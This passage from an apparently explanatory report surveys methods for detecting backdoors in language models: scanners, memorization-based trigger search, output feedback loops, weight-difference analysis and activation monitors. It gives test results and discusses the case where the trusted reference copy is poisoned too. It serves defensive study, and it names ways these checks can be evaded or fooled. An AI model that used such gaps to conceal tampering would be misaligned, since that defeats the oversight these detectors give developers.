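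Tanveer tested it on 22 models, using only the parts that need no clean copy:

| Actual state | Labeled "backdoored" | Labeled "suspicious" | Labeled "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "backdoored" label looks useful, but the "suspicious" label is almost uninformative because every clean model received it. Zero false alarms in 17 models is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 16 percent, and Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on some of those models. The scanner can help investigators find evidence but can't certify that a model is safe.

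Comparing weights can also produce false alarms. In a separate test, the comparison flagged two backdoored models and a harmlessly fine-tuned one. Comparing answers can miss tampering. One backdoored model's top-ranked token matched the original model's at every position checked in eight test prompts.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on models memorizing some of their poisoned training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner extracts this text, looks for recurring phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

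Other tests suggest that memorization isn't always a reliable sign of tampering. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 texts freely generated by a backdoored model was related to its backdoor. In a smaller test, Tanveer recovered the planted output from a model trained on poisoned data in 31 of 39 attempts, but never from a model whose weights had been edited directly. A search based on memorized text may therefore be better at detecting data poisoning than weight tampering.

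*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed models' answers back to them as new questions. Across six models, this found a trigger in 2.16 percent of rounds, compared with 0.83 percent when the researchers repeated the same prompt. It raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent, it would take about 137 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding a trigger, and running that many on a clean model would carry about a 20 percent chance of a false alarm.

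Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference affects each token. It then compares each token's score with the same token's scores in several clean fine-tuned models, because ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others.

The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes reduced false alarms from two of six clean models to none. But attackers who knew the method could defeat it, and Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion weights. Khilar also cites proofs that no efficient test of the weights can find certain specially constructed backdoors in some kinds of neural network.

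A backdoor may be easier to notice when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a detector that monitors a model's internal activity. Without knowing the trigger, it recognized imminent bad behavior in test models with an AUC above 0.99. The detector may not work as well on other models or on backdoors designed to evade it.

### If the trusted copy is poisoned too

Most of these methods compare a model with something the tester trusts. If both have the same backdoor, the comparison may find nothing.

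| Method | Trusted reference it needs | What happens if the reference has the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for bad answers directly | None, though someone must judge the answers | It still works if the behavior appears |
| Comparing how often models give an answer | Answers from a trusted copy | Both show the same slant |
| Watching for any change | The service's earlier answers | It detects only later changes |
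| Checking which model a service runs | The claimed weights | The service passes |
| Recomputing answers | Weights, prompt and serving software | The answers match |
| Commitments | The approved weights | The proof is valid for the poisoned model |
| Khilar's weight analysis | The original model and clean fine-tuned versions | Subtraction can remove the evidence |
| Tanveer's scanner without weight comparison, and Microsoft's scanner | No clean copy of the model | They can still find the backdoor |

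Poisoned training data is harder to deal with than an altered checkpoint, because the first finished model may already contain the backdoor, leaving the developer with no clean copy. The developer could restart training from a checkpoint saved before the poison entered, but comparing that checkpoint's answers with the finished model's would not reliably reveal the backdoor, since the two would differ for many legitimate reasons.
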